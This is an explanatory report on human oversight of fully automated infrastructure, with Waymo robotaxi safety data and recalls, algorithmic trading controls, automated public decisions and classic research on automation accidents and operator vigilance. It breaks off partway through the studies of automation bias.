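# Human oversight of fully automated infrastructure and its effect on technological harm

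## What fully automated infrastructure is and what people still do in it

In fully automated infrastructure, software makes and carries out routine decisions without human involvement. Computers now trade shares, drive taxis, balance electricity grids and decide applications to public agencies in this way. People still design, change, watch and repair these systems, and answer for what they do. Human oversight is the part of that work that aims to prevent or limit harm, such as injuries, financial losses, interrupted services or wrong decisions about someone's benefits.

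*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) uses the European Union's definition of infrastructure: physical or virtual assets or systems essential to vital functions of society, such as health, safety, security and economic well-being. A 2022 EU directive lists eleven sectors, including energy, transport, banking, drinking water, digital infrastructure and public administration. This report also counts robotaxi fleets and trading firms as infrastructure, although no society depends on a single one, because they operate within those sectors and their failures affect people who never chose to use them.

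### Full automation in transport, finance and public services

Waymo, the leading robotaxi company, had 3,000 AI-driven vehicles in February 2026 and gave more than 400,000 rides a week, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). The EU's approval rules for "fully automated vehicles", *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), sort driving tasks by how long they take. Steering within a lane and braking for a hazard take milliseconds, while choosing a lane or overtaking takes seconds. The automated system must perform all of these tasks itself. Choosing the destination and scheduling the trip fall outside the driving task.

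The EU rules for "fully" automated vehicles cover only those in a predefined area, on a predefined route or in a set parking facility. Engineers would mostly call that Level 4, or "high" automation. In the joint ISO and SAE International standard, which appears in iTeh Standards' *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, "full driving automation" means Level 5, a car that can drive itself wherever a person could.

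In finance the usual term is algorithmic trading. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises trading firms, defines this in its handbook's *algorithmic trading* entry as trading in which a computer sets the timing, price or quantity of orders with "limited or no human intervention". The FCA's *high-frequency algorithmic trading technique* entry is stricter and requires that no person intervene in individual trades or orders. A firm may run either kind with AI or with simple fixed rules. Many firms keep people in control of the trading process, but they still fall within the definition, according to EU guidance reported by the law firm Macfarlanes.

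Finland automates some decisions in public services. The Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making* page defines an automated decision as one made without human review or approval. Officials write the processing rules in advance, so no AI is needed. The agency automates a decision only when the case requires no individual judgment or a person has already made that judgment. It sends all other cases to an employee. Under the same 2023 legislation, Finnish Customs does not use automated decisions to impose sanctions on customers.

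When a person signs what a computer has drafted, it is harder to say whether the decision was automated. At PRH, the Finnish registration office, a system may prepare a draft for the officer in charge, and the law does not count the result as an automated decision. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, applies a stricter test. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) considers a decision in effect automated if the officer accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. Where officers rely heavily on recommendations, the EDPS would have agencies presume that decisions are automated and design their oversight to match. A signature is therefore weak evidence that a person made the decision, and how often officers depart from the draft and how long they spend on it would be better evidence.

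### Four ways to divide the work between people and machines

Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four arrangements for overseeing embodied AI (robots, drones and vehicles that act in the physical world) and recommend each for particular decisions.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Decisions for which Sharma and Pursiainen recommend it |
|---|---|---|
| Human in the loop | Approves each action before the system carries it out | Restoring or reconfiguring a service, and other decisions where an error could do major physical, social or environmental harm |
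| Human on the loop | Watches, and can interrupt, override or take back control | Steady operation and predictive maintenance (repairing equipment before it fails) |
| Human in command | Sets goals, safety limits and the thresholds for calling in a person | Crises and disaster recovery, where someone must make political, legal or ethical trade-offs |
| Full automation | Has no routine part | Routine operation, and physical corrections too fast for a person, such as balancing load on a grid within milliseconds |

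If the person does nothing, a system with a human in the loop holds the action, while a system with a human on the loop carries it out.

Human involvement does not always increase with the possible harm. Sharma and Pursiainen assign the prevention of cascading electrical failures to full automation because people are physically too slow to act, even though few errors on a grid could do more harm. They do so on the condition that engineers have already assured safety through design and safeguards, so people have to exercise their judgment earlier, when they design the system.

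The scheme is a reasoned proposal, and the paper reports no trial of it. The paper describes the four arrangements as ideal types, which one system may combine or switch between. For transport, it suggests a human on the loop during routine running and closer human control in emergencies. For hospital robots, it makes approval the default. It gives little attention to banking, finance and public administration because those sectors use few robots, so applying the scheme to a trading algorithm or a benefits system is an extrapolation, though a fairly natural one.

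Robotaxis do not fit well into the categories of human in the loop and human on the loop. Waymo's staff provide remote assistance, which means they answer requests from the driving software, and the software can reject their advice. They are neither in the loop, because the car can usually proceed without an answer, nor on the loop, because nobody watches a vehicle until its software requests help. Staff can therefore help only if the software detects that it has a problem. The EDPS warns against assuming that automated systems will hand over control in unusual situations, because many have no reliable way to assess their own limits.

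### The people behind a fully automated system

When a system makes the decision instead of a driver, trader or clerk, people still do a good deal of work, most of it before or after the decision.

Trading rules show how much people do before an automated system runs. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), an investment firm must set limits before deploying an algorithm on how many financial instruments it may trade, the price, value and number of its orders, the positions it may build up and the number of venues it may use. A person designated by senior management must authorise the deployment and any substantial update. For each material change to the software, the firm must record what changed, when, who made the change and who approved it. The firm must also employ enough skilled staff to manage and monitor its algorithms, and it remains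 fully responsible for its duties even if it buys the software from a supplier.

Once a system is running, other people deal with the problems that arise. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), from the Office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, records that seven driverless-vehicle companies told the office they rely on remote human helpers. Waymo has about 70 on duty worldwide at any time, or one for every 43 vehicles if the whole fleet is out. A US-based Waymo team responds to collisions, deals with the police and arranges towing, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). In Finland, a person who receives a negative automated decision can apply for an administrative review, which also needs people to run it.

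These systems can still be called fully automated, because they make routine decisions without a person. But how often people step in matters. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) treats a need for frequent intervention as a sign of deficient design, and advises against using such a system until its owners have dealt with the risks. The checklist is for EU institutions that process personal data, but its test would suit robotaxis equally well. Outsiders cannot apply it to them because all seven companies declined to tell Senator Markey's office how often their helpers intervene. Markey, a critic of the industry, reads the refusals as a bad sign. At the least, they leave a gap in the evidence that the companies could close.

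### Five acts of oversight

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of an AI system, and measures its effectiveness by how much it lowers the likelihood and severity of harm. The paper divides oversight into monitoring and intervening. Intervening covers acts as different as correcting one output and retraining a model, so for infrastructure it is more useful to divide oversight into approving, monitoring, stopping, taking over and reviewing afterwards.

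Approving means giving permission in advance, either for one action or for a rule that will govern millions of them. A person might confirm a single manoeuvre for a stationary robotaxi, for example, while a manager who authorises a trading algorithm will probably never see most of its orders. The EDPS regards oversight during operation as potentially the most consequential kind, because an operator can still step in before an output takes effect. Nobody can step in that quickly when a system acts in milliseconds, so people have to exercise oversight when they approve the rule.

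Monitoring a system means looking for signs of trouble among mostly normal signals. Gaube and colleagues give three conditions for success: the relevant information must reach the overseer, who must notice it and interpret it correctly. A dashboard can display the information without the overseer noticing it or interpreting it correctly. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* (2021) counts limits on human attention among the reasons to distrust that term. These limits matter a great deal when deciding what role a person should have.

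Stopping an automated system halts its activity but does not replace it. European trading rules require "kill functionality", a kill switch that lets a firm immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders at every venue. To use it selectively, the firm must know which algorithm, trader or client is responsible for each order. Completed trades stand, so the firm may still hold a large position after stopping. Operators also need the authority to stop a system, and the EDPS checklist asks for operators who can halt an entire system when they suspect a systemic fault, without fear of reprisal.

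Taking over a system's work demands more than stopping the system, because the person needs current knowledge of the situation and the skill to act on it. Some designs don't allow it. Under the EU vehicle rules, a remote operator may tell the vehicle to stop safely or confirm a manoeuvre it proposes while stationary, but may not drive it. Tesla told Markey's office that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour. In public agencies, taking over is routine because employees handle the cases that the rules exclude.

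People can use records of what the system did to review its decisions afterwards. This cannot undo harm that has already happened, but it can prevent future harm and sometimes correct a wrong decision. The EDPS suggests reviewing a fixed share of logged decisions, for example 10%, including both favourable and unfavourable outcomes. Trading firms must review their algorithms every year and fix any deficiencies.

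An organisation can assign all five acts and still have little oversight. Gaube and colleagues warn of an illusion of control when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it. The question for each act is therefore whether the person could tell that something was wrong and do anything about it in time.

### How failures spread, and where a system can stop

Tight coupling is a design in which one part's failure reaches the next before anyone can step in. Sharma and Pursiainen connect it with what safety researchers call "normal accidents", in which a small internal disturbance spreads through a network's dependencies and grows into a system-wide outage. Failures often spread from one sector to another through electricity and communications, because so much else relies on them. A buffer, such as a battery that keeps a water pump running for six hours, loosens the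 coupling by giving people time to act.

In a common-mode failure, one fault or condition makes many units, or a unit and its backup, fail together. Suppose a main controller and its backup each fail on one day in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail on the same day about once in a million days. But if a tenth of each controller's failures come from a shared cause, such as the same faulty software update, both fail about once in 10,000 days, a hundred times as often. A backup running the same software therefore protects against a broken machine but hardly at all against a mistake in the code. Thousands of identical vehicles in a fleet likewise share every flaw in their software.

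A safe state is the condition a system should enter when it cannot continue. For vehicles, EU law calls it a minimal risk condition and defines it as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposal for guidance on new UN rules, lists several possible stopping places: in the lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in the nearest parking space. Stopping in the lane may protect the passengers of one car, but if a common-mode failure stops hundreds of cars that way at once, they can block the streets for other traffic, including ambulances. Other infrastructure has no obvious safe state. People lose income when a benefits system stops paying, and hospital patients are put at risk when the electricity supply stops.

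### Who does the overseeing

The organisation that runs the system, called the operator, does most of the human oversight. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between staff who handle single outputs in real time, developers who look for patterns across many outputs, and compliance officers who enforce legal and contractual duties. One person may hold several of these roles, but trading rules separate some of them so that the people who run an algorithm cannot conceal unauthorised trading from those who control its risks.

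Regulators oversee the operator and the manufacturer, usually from a distance. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that manufacturers must run audited safety management systems, monitor and report performance after deployment, and equip vehicles to store safety data for later inspection. In finance, the EU's markets regulator, ESMA (2026), has given national supervisors a non-binding briefing on algorithmic trading that partly covers firms' growing use of AI. Auditors, inside or outside the firm, check whether its documented controls exist in practice. Courts generally get involved last, when somebody disputes a decision or seeks compensation, and the legal duties of oversight help to settle who is responsible for the harm.

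Anyone who runs or regulates such a system naturally starts by estimating how large, fast and likely the harm would be, compared with people doing the same job. That estimate helps them decide which decisions need a person and in what role, and they then need enough trained staff to fill those roles. Automatic limits and stops are needed for failures that happen too fast for those staff to handle. Changes need checking before they reach the whole system, and essential services need a way to continue by hand when the automation is down. People affected by wrong decisions need protection and a way to get those decisions corrected. The last step is to decide who is responsible for any harm that remains.

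## Judging whether automation makes harm larger, faster or rarer

Arguments about the dangers of automation often fail to distinguish four quantities: how often harm occurs, how large a single event is, how fast the harm grows, and how likely failures are to happen together. Automation can improve one of these and worsen another. A robotaxi fleet may crash less often than human drivers but could still fail in every car on the same morning. A trading firm with a good record can lose hundreds of millions of dollars within an hour, as Knight Capital did in 2012.

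### How large one failure can get

When a system keeps repeating the same mistake, a rough estimate of the damage is:

*harm = wrong actions per minute × harm per action × time to stop*

The system's reach, meaning the number of people, accounts or vehicles it can affect, limits the total harm. Time to stop is the time from the first wrong action to the last, including the time needed to detect the problem, decide what to do and halt the system.

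In a hypothetical benefits agency, a payment program with a faulty rule wrongly suspends 20 payments a minute, and each suspension costs the recipient $50 in late fees and borrowing. If staff need 40 minutes to stop it, the program makes 800 suspensions and causes $40,000 of harm. If only 600 payments are due that day, it runs out of payments to suspend after half an hour, and the harm is $30,000. A clerk who misread the same rule might suspend 20 payments a day for a five-day week before a colleague noticed, causing 100 suspensions and $5,000 of harm, as much as the program causes in five minutes.

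The agency may still do slightly less harm by using the program instead of the clerk, even though the program's failures are eight times as large. If the program fails like this once in ten years, its 800 suspensions cost $4,000 a year on average. If clerks make their week-long mistake once a year, that costs $5,000 a year.

The estimate assumes a steady rate, which is often wrong. In a tightly coupled system, the rate climbs as one failure sets off others. If the number of wrong suspensions per minute doubled every ten minutes, there would be 3,000 in the same 40 minutes, given enough payments to suspend. The harm per action can also grow. One stalled car delays a few people, but many stalled at once can block a district, as happened to Waymo in a San Francisco blackout. Harm often continues after the last wrong action too. People whose benefits have been suspended go without money until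 the agency restores their payments, so for benefits, how quickly the agency restores payments probably matters more than how quickly it stops the system.

Even so, the formula helps show what people can do and when. Engineers can reduce the rate, the harm per action and the reach in advance. European trading rules, for example, require firms to limit the number and value of an algorithm's orders. The time it takes to stop the system depends much more on what people and automatic safeguards do during an incident.

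### A thousand drivers and a fleet of a thousand cars

Suppose 1,000 drivers each make a dangerous error on one day in 1,000, independently of one another. They are then replaced by 1,000 cars running the same software, which has one flaw that an unusual condition triggers in every car on one day in 1,000. Both groups average one error a day, but the drivers' errors are spread over many days, while the cars make 1,000 errors on one day in 1,000 and none on the rest.

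| | 1,000 independent drivers | 1,000 cars with one shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average errors per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days without any error | 37% | 99.9% |
| Typical worst day in 1,000 | 5 or 6 errors | 1,000 errors |
| Chance of ten or more errors in a day | About 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1,000 |

Although the two groups make equally many errors in the long run, they would usually do different amounts of harm, because the harm from an error depends on how many others occur that day. For example, a city with enough ambulances for nine serious crashes a day would run short about once in 25,000 years with the drivers and about once in three years with the fleet.

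Both groups are idealised. Real drivers are not independent, since ice, fog and New Year's Eve affect many of them at once. The cars in a real fleet seldom all meet the triggering condition at once, so the operator has a chance to act. If the operator halts the fleet after ten cars have erred, the flaw causes ten errors in 1,000 days, while the drivers cause about 1,000. The fleet then makes about a hundredth as many errors on average, and only ten on its worst day. Whether a shared flaw is worse than ordinary human error therefore depends heavily on how long the operator takes to stop the fleet.

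A crash rate measures only the average, so it would be the same for the two groups in the table. A researcher who watched the flawed fleet for a year would have a 69% chance of seeing no errors.

### What Waymo's crash record shows

The evidence on how often robotaxis crash is good, but nearly all of it concerns Waymo. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, makes companies report crashes but not mileage. Only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for outsiders to work out a crash rate. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research body, criticises this gap in the data in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026).

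Waymo's own researchers wrote the newest peer-reviewed paper that the company cites for its crash-rate method, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). It covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. The researchers built the human benchmark from police reports and state mileage data, and matched it to the vehicle types, road types and places in which Waymo drove. Waymo's cars had significantly fewer crashes involving any reported injury, an airbag deployment, or a serious injury or death. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where injury crashes were 96% lower (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%). None of the eleven crash types showed a statistically significant increase.

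Waymo has since extended the comparison on its website to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. It reports 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than the human benchmark, or about three instead of an expected 58. Injury crashes of any severity and crashes in which an airbag deployed were each 82% lower, but front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% lower.

Researchers outside the company reached a similar result with a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS preprint, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports of 736 crashes involving self-driving cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Waymo's rate was 68% lower than the human drivers' rate of 4.06, with a confidence interval of 60% to 75%. The study is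 not completely independent, since the mileage came from Waymo and two of the study's authors had worked with Waymo's researchers on a checklist for such comparisons, but it is the best check available on the company's figures.

The choice of benchmark makes a large difference. For San Francisco, Waymo estimates that human drivers would have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues at the IIHS put the figure at 1.27. Waymo adds an allowance for injury crashes not reported to the police, about a third of the total, and gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars operate. The IIHS figure covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and makes no such allowance. Both benchmarks are open to question, but Waymo's own count of its injury crashes in the city, 0.67 per million miles, is about half of even the lower one.

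Empty cars are harder to account for. Nearly half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to injure. Waymo responds that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and that airbag crashes have fallen by about as much as injury crashes. This is a good answer, but it doesn't show exactly how much of the fall in injuries comes from empty seats.

Some critics would prefer to compare robotaxis only with sober, attentive drivers, since the human average includes drunk and distracted ones, but nobody has reliable mileage for sober, attentive drivers alone. Waymo describes a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles that partly addresses another objection, that robotaxis are safer simply because they are newer cars. Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer bodily-injury claims than human-driven cars from model years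 2018 to 2021.

None of this settles whether Waymo's cars cause fewer deaths. The IIHS sample included no fatal crashes, but human drivers in the same areas were involved in only one per 45 million miles. A fleet as deadly as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of driving 50 million miles without a fatal crash. At the same rate, human drivers would be involved in about six fatal crashes over 271 million miles. A Texas law firm's page, *Has Waymo caused a fatal crash*, counts three fatal crashes involving Waymo vehicles through August 2026 and notes that their cause remains unproven. If those figures are roughly comparable, a fleet no safer than human drivers would have about a 15% chance of three or fewer fatal crashes. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistical test of deaths.

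The figures also leave out freeways, because Waymo has driven too few miles on them, and none of the cities in the comparison gets much snow.

### Shared flaws and shared repairs

Waymo's recalls show that a fleet with a low crash rate can still have a common-mode failure. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 put the same defect in 3,067 vehicles. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Combined with an existing feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles, such as buses, this change caused the software to classify some cars that had stopped for a school bus as being in its way. Those cars then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

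The first known case was on 22 September. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such incidents, and a company committee decided on 30 October to issue an urgent fix. The fix reached the cars in stages between 5 and 17 November. The rollout ended eight weeks after the first known case, and more than five of those weeks passed before the committee's decision. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, or roughly 16 million miles over the eight weeks. The company linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the defect.

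When robotaxis run the same software, one car passing a school bus gives regulators fairly strong evidence about all of them, whereas a human driver doing so is weak evidence about other drivers. When NHTSA opened its investigation in October 2025, it reasoned from one incident and the fleet's weekly mileage that earlier incidents were likely.

The repair does not seem to have fully solved the problem. The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, is examining incidents in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026, about two months after the rollout. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that, according to NHTSA, most of the incidents came after Waymo had declared the fix complete. St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle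 enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (2026) reports Waymo's statement that it has received no school-bus citations since March, and gives totals of 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta.

These counts are hard to reconcile. An email to Waymo from NHTSA's Tanya Topka, apparently sent before the December recall, cites 19 incidents in Austin, so the later ones may belong to a different set. The fix may also have cured the defect Waymo identified, and something else may now cause the same behaviour. NHTSA's inquiry is meant to establish the causes. Until it does, the safest reading is that Waymo repaired one fault quickly by the standards of car recalls but did not make its cars reliable around school buses.

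Waymo had no finished remedy for the defects behind two 2026 recalls when it notified NHTSA, so it restricted where the cars could go. In one recall, NHTSA said a car might slow down and then drive into standing water on a higher-speed road. This defect affected 3,791 vehicles, according to the recall listing *Ads software may allow vehicle to drive onto a flooded roadway* (2026). Waymo tightened the weather limits and updated the maps, and every affected car had the changes by 20 April. In the other recall, NHTSA found that a car might enter a closed construction zone on a freeway and continue at speed, so Waymo restricted freeway driving.

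Waymo can change the behaviour of every car within days, provided that someone has noticed the problem and the change is sound. No authority could do this with human drivers. After one driver enters a flooded road, a safety campaign may reach some of the others, and most will forget it. But software updates can also introduce new faults, as one did with the school-bus defect.

### Driverless metros

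Metros have run without drivers for much longer than cars have. Lille opened a driverless line in 1983, and by 2018 the International Association of Public Transport counted 64 fully automated lines in 42 cities. Most rely on fixed signalling rules and need no AI.

Driverless trains have had serious accidents, but few for the number of passengers they carry. In Osaka in 1993, a train failed to stop at a terminus, injuring more than 200 people. In Yokohama in 2019, a broken wire caused a train to run in the wrong direction and hit the buffers, injuring 14. In Kuala Lumpur in 2021, an empty train driven by hand ran into an automated one, injuring more than 200. Nobody died in these three accidents. In Shanghai in 2022, a passenger died after becoming trapped at the platform doors of a driverless line.

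A list of accidents doesn't give an accident rate, and driverless metros are hard to compare fairly with driven ones. Driverless lines tend to be newer, and many have platform doors that keep people off the track, which would also make a line with drivers safer. Their good record is therefore better evidence of what full automation can achieve in a closed environment than of the effect of removing the driver. Robotaxis lack the advantages of a metro, where the control system has a record of where every train should be, nothing else uses the track, and a stopped train is usually safe.

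### Whether some accidents are inevitable

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a different reason to expect large failures in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He thought the danger came from combining complexity with tight coupling. In a complex system, parts interact in ways that designers did not foresee and operators cannot understand at the time. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so people have time to work out what has gone wrong. A railway is tightly coupled but fairly simple, so engineers can foresee most of its failures and guard against them, which would help to explain the metros' record. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that small failures there will sooner or later combine into an accident that nobody could have predicted or stopped. He called such accidents "normal"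 because they follow from the structure of the system, however rare they are.

Perrow argued that extra safety devices offer limited protection, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. He also saw limits to better management. Complexity requires people on the spot to use their own judgment, while tight coupling requires central control and rehearsed responses, and he did not believe that one organisation could do both. He concluded that society should abandon nuclear power and nuclear weapons, but could keep other risky technologies, such as aviation and chemical plants, and try to improve them.

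High-reliability researchers, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at Berkeley, replied with evidence from organisations that seemed to combine central discipline with local judgment. In the 1980s they studied air traffic control, electricity operations and US Navy aircraft carriers, where people did fast and dangerous work with remarkably few serious accidents. These organisations trained constantly, kept spare capacity and encouraged people to report their own mistakes. In quiet periods senior staff made the decisions, but under pressure whoever knew most about the problem made them. If an organisation can work both ways, Perrow's dilemma is less severe than he thought.

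The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and sided more with Perrow. The military had money, discipline and plenty of backups, yet Sagan found a series of near-accidents, some of which the backups had helped to cause. A few decades without disaster cannot show that one will never come, but Perrow's theory is also hard to test, because it gives no date or rate for the inevitable accident and so is compatible with any safety record. The two theories disagree largely about how low the risk can go, which neither quantifies.

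The school-bus defect fits Perrow's account of complexity, because two features that each made sense combined to produce behaviour the designers had not intended. It does not fit the other half of his account, tight coupling, because one car's error did not cause the next. The cars failed alike because they ran the same software. Looser coupling would do little about that kind of failure, but running different software in different vehicles might help.

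The high-reliability findings are harder to apply to full automation because they depend on experienced people who notice, while doing the work, when something is slightly off. A fully automated system has few such people, or none, during routine operation. The operator has to develop the same attentiveness in the engineers and analysts who monitor the data. Waymo's staff took weeks to notice the rise in school-bus incidents.

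### What a fair comparison needs

A fair comparison has to measure an automated system and the manual system it replaces in the same way. Incident counts are almost useless for this. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) compared reported incidents in California with 23.4 million autonomous miles driven from 2020 to 2024, and concluded that the counts probably reflected growing use more than growing risk. When mileage data are missing, researchers can compare the mix of crash types, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that reports to NHTSA. This method can show which types are unusually common among driverless car crashes, but not whether driverless cars crash more or less often than human drivers.

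Crash rates also depend on whether they count crashes or crashed vehicles. If two human drivers each travel 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100. A robotaxi company's figures count its own vehicles, so they should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles. For the United States in 2022, Waymo gives rates of 3.3 crashed vehicles and 1.9 crashes per million miles. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares its rate of 1.67 incidents with about 2.1 police-reported crashes. That appears to be the less suitable figure, so the comparison probably makes the autonomous cars look worse than it should.

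Robotaxis may also increase the total amount of driving, which Teoh and colleagues warn could reduce or reverse the benefit to the population. Waymo replies that overall mileage would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel the benefit, but this does not seem the right calculation. If robotaxis have 82% fewer injury crashes per mile and replace human-driven miles, they could drive about five and a half times as many miles as they replace before injury crashes rose. If their passengers would otherwise have taken a train or stayed at home, every robotaxi mile adds crash risk. The overall effect therefore depends on which trips robotaxis replace, which can't be determined from crash rates.

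Crash rates also leave out harms that involve no crash, such as an ambulance stuck behind stalled cars. School-bus violations need a separate measure, ideally how often robotaxis and human drivers on the same routes pass illegally when they encounter a stopped bus. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers do this before deciding on the recall, but the recall report does not give the figures. Averages don't show whether failures happened at the same time, so operators should publish how many vehicles failed together in their worst event and how long it lasted.

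In public services and finance, the weakest part of a comparison between automated and manual systems is often the data on manual errors. Clerks and traders made mistakes too, but few organisations counted them as carefully as they now count software errors. An agency that plans to automate its decisions should first measure how often its staff get them wrong and how long those errors last, because it can't do so after the staff have moved to other work.

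## Choosing which decisions need a person, and in what role

Once an operator has estimated the harm a decision could do, it can work out what role, if any, a person should have. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, go mainly by risk. They would let AI decide alone when the risk is low, have a person supervise it when the risk is moderate, and limit it to supporting a human decision-maker when the risk is high. This works well enough for a sentencing decision or a planned operation, but it would also give a person the final say over an emergency stop, which is dangerous and takes about a second. It is better to ask about time first:

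1. Estimate how soon a wrong decision does harm that nobody can reverse.
2. Estimate how long a person needs to notice the problem, understand it and act. Use a slow person on a bad day, not the average. If this takes longer than the harm does, leave the decision to the machine and have people set its limits in advance and review its record afterwards.
3. If there is time, ask whether the person has information that the machine lacks, or could get it.
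4. Ask whether the person can change the outcome. This takes authority, a control that works and enough minutes for each case.
5. If the person passes all these tests, compare the harm from waiting with the harm from a wrong action. If waiting is cheap, put the person in the loop, so that nothing happens without approval. If waiting is costly and mistakes can be undone, put the person on the loop.

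The second step amounts to a simple condition:

*time to notice + time to understand + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible*

### Braking, freezing a payment and refusing a benefit

A car travelling at 45 miles per hour covers about 20 metres a second, so it would reach a pedestrian who steps out 30 metres ahead in about 1.5 seconds. In the studies reviewed in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), people who had let a car drive itself took an average of 2.72 seconds to respond, even when the car prompted them. The braking decision therefore fails at the second step, and the machine should make it. People still decide where the car may drive, how hard it may brake and how much testing it needs first.

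Suppose a bank's software detects signs that a fraudster is emptying a customer's account. The money may be unrecoverable within minutes, so waiting for an employee is dangerous. Freezing an honest payment also does harm, but more slowly, since the customer may miss a rent payment in a day or two. The bank can therefore split the decision. The software freezes the payment at once, with an employee on the loop who has the power to lift the freeze. The employee is in the loop for the release, which she approves or refuses within a few hours. Before deciding, she can telephone the customer for information the software lacks.

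A benefit refusal leaves much more time for review. An applicant who is wrongly refused may fall behind on bills over days or weeks. A caseworker can ask about a missing document or an illness that the file doesn't mention. Since the agency can wait a day before refusing someone, it should put a caseworker in the loop for refusals and could let software grant the clear cases. But this only helps if she has time to look into each case and is allowed to disagree. If she has to sign 200 refusals by five o'clock, she fails the fourth step, and the agency has in effect automated its refusals.

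### Bainbridge's ironies

The procedure treats a person's abilities as fixed, but automation changes them, usually for the worse. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made the classic argument for this in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). She wrote about chemical plants, power stations and aircraft, none of which used AI in the modern sense.

Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" argues that designers automate a job because they consider the human operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. In practice, the operator monitors the machine and takes over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may control the plant like a beginner. It also requires knowing what the plant is currently doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to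 30 minutes before their shift to learn this, but a monitor called to an emergency has to act without that preparation. Because something has usually gone wrong by then, the operator also needs more skill than in normal running.

Watching the machine is no easier. People can't stay alert for long to a display that rarely changes, so designers add alarms, and then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Too many alarms are also a problem. In 2022, a Citigroup trader dismissed hundreds of warnings before a mistaken sale. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. The deepest difficulty is that a firm installs a computer because it decides faster and better than a person, and then asks a person to check its decisions. Bainbridge thought that a person could at most judge whether the results looked acceptable.

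Her remedies, like the procedure above, depend on how quickly a failure develops. If a plant can shut down cheaply, it should do so automatically. If a failure develops within seconds, the response must be automatic, and if engineers cannot make one reliable and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant. For slower failures, people can gain time with responses they have practised on a simulator until they can perform them without thinking. She concluded that the most successful systems may need the most spending on training, since their operators get the least practice.

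*Ironies of Automation* supports its argument with a few studies, and some of the argument is too strong. It claims that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective watch for more than about half an hour, citing the psychologist Norman Mackworth. In Mackworth's best-known experiment, reported in *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search* (1948), people watched a pointer step around a blank dial for two hours and reported any double steps, which came twelve times every half-hour. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and between 26% and 28% in each later one. That is a serious decline, but they still caught nearly three-quarters. Real faults are usually much rarer, though, which probably makes them harder to catch.

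### Complacency and bias in the laboratory

Boredom is one reason people miss automation failures, and complacency is another. People with other things to do stop checking a machine that has earned their trust. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced "complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic system watched the engines. They caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability was constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability kept changing. When watching the engines was their only task, they caught nearly all of them. Checking a trusted machine less often is a fairly sensible way to divide one's attention, but it stops working when the machine fails.

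Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output over contrary evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, gave students a simulated flying task with instruments that were always correct. Some students also had a computer aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who had only the instruments. When the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted, about 65% of responses followed the aid. Later studies have found the same bias in experts, and training does not remove it.

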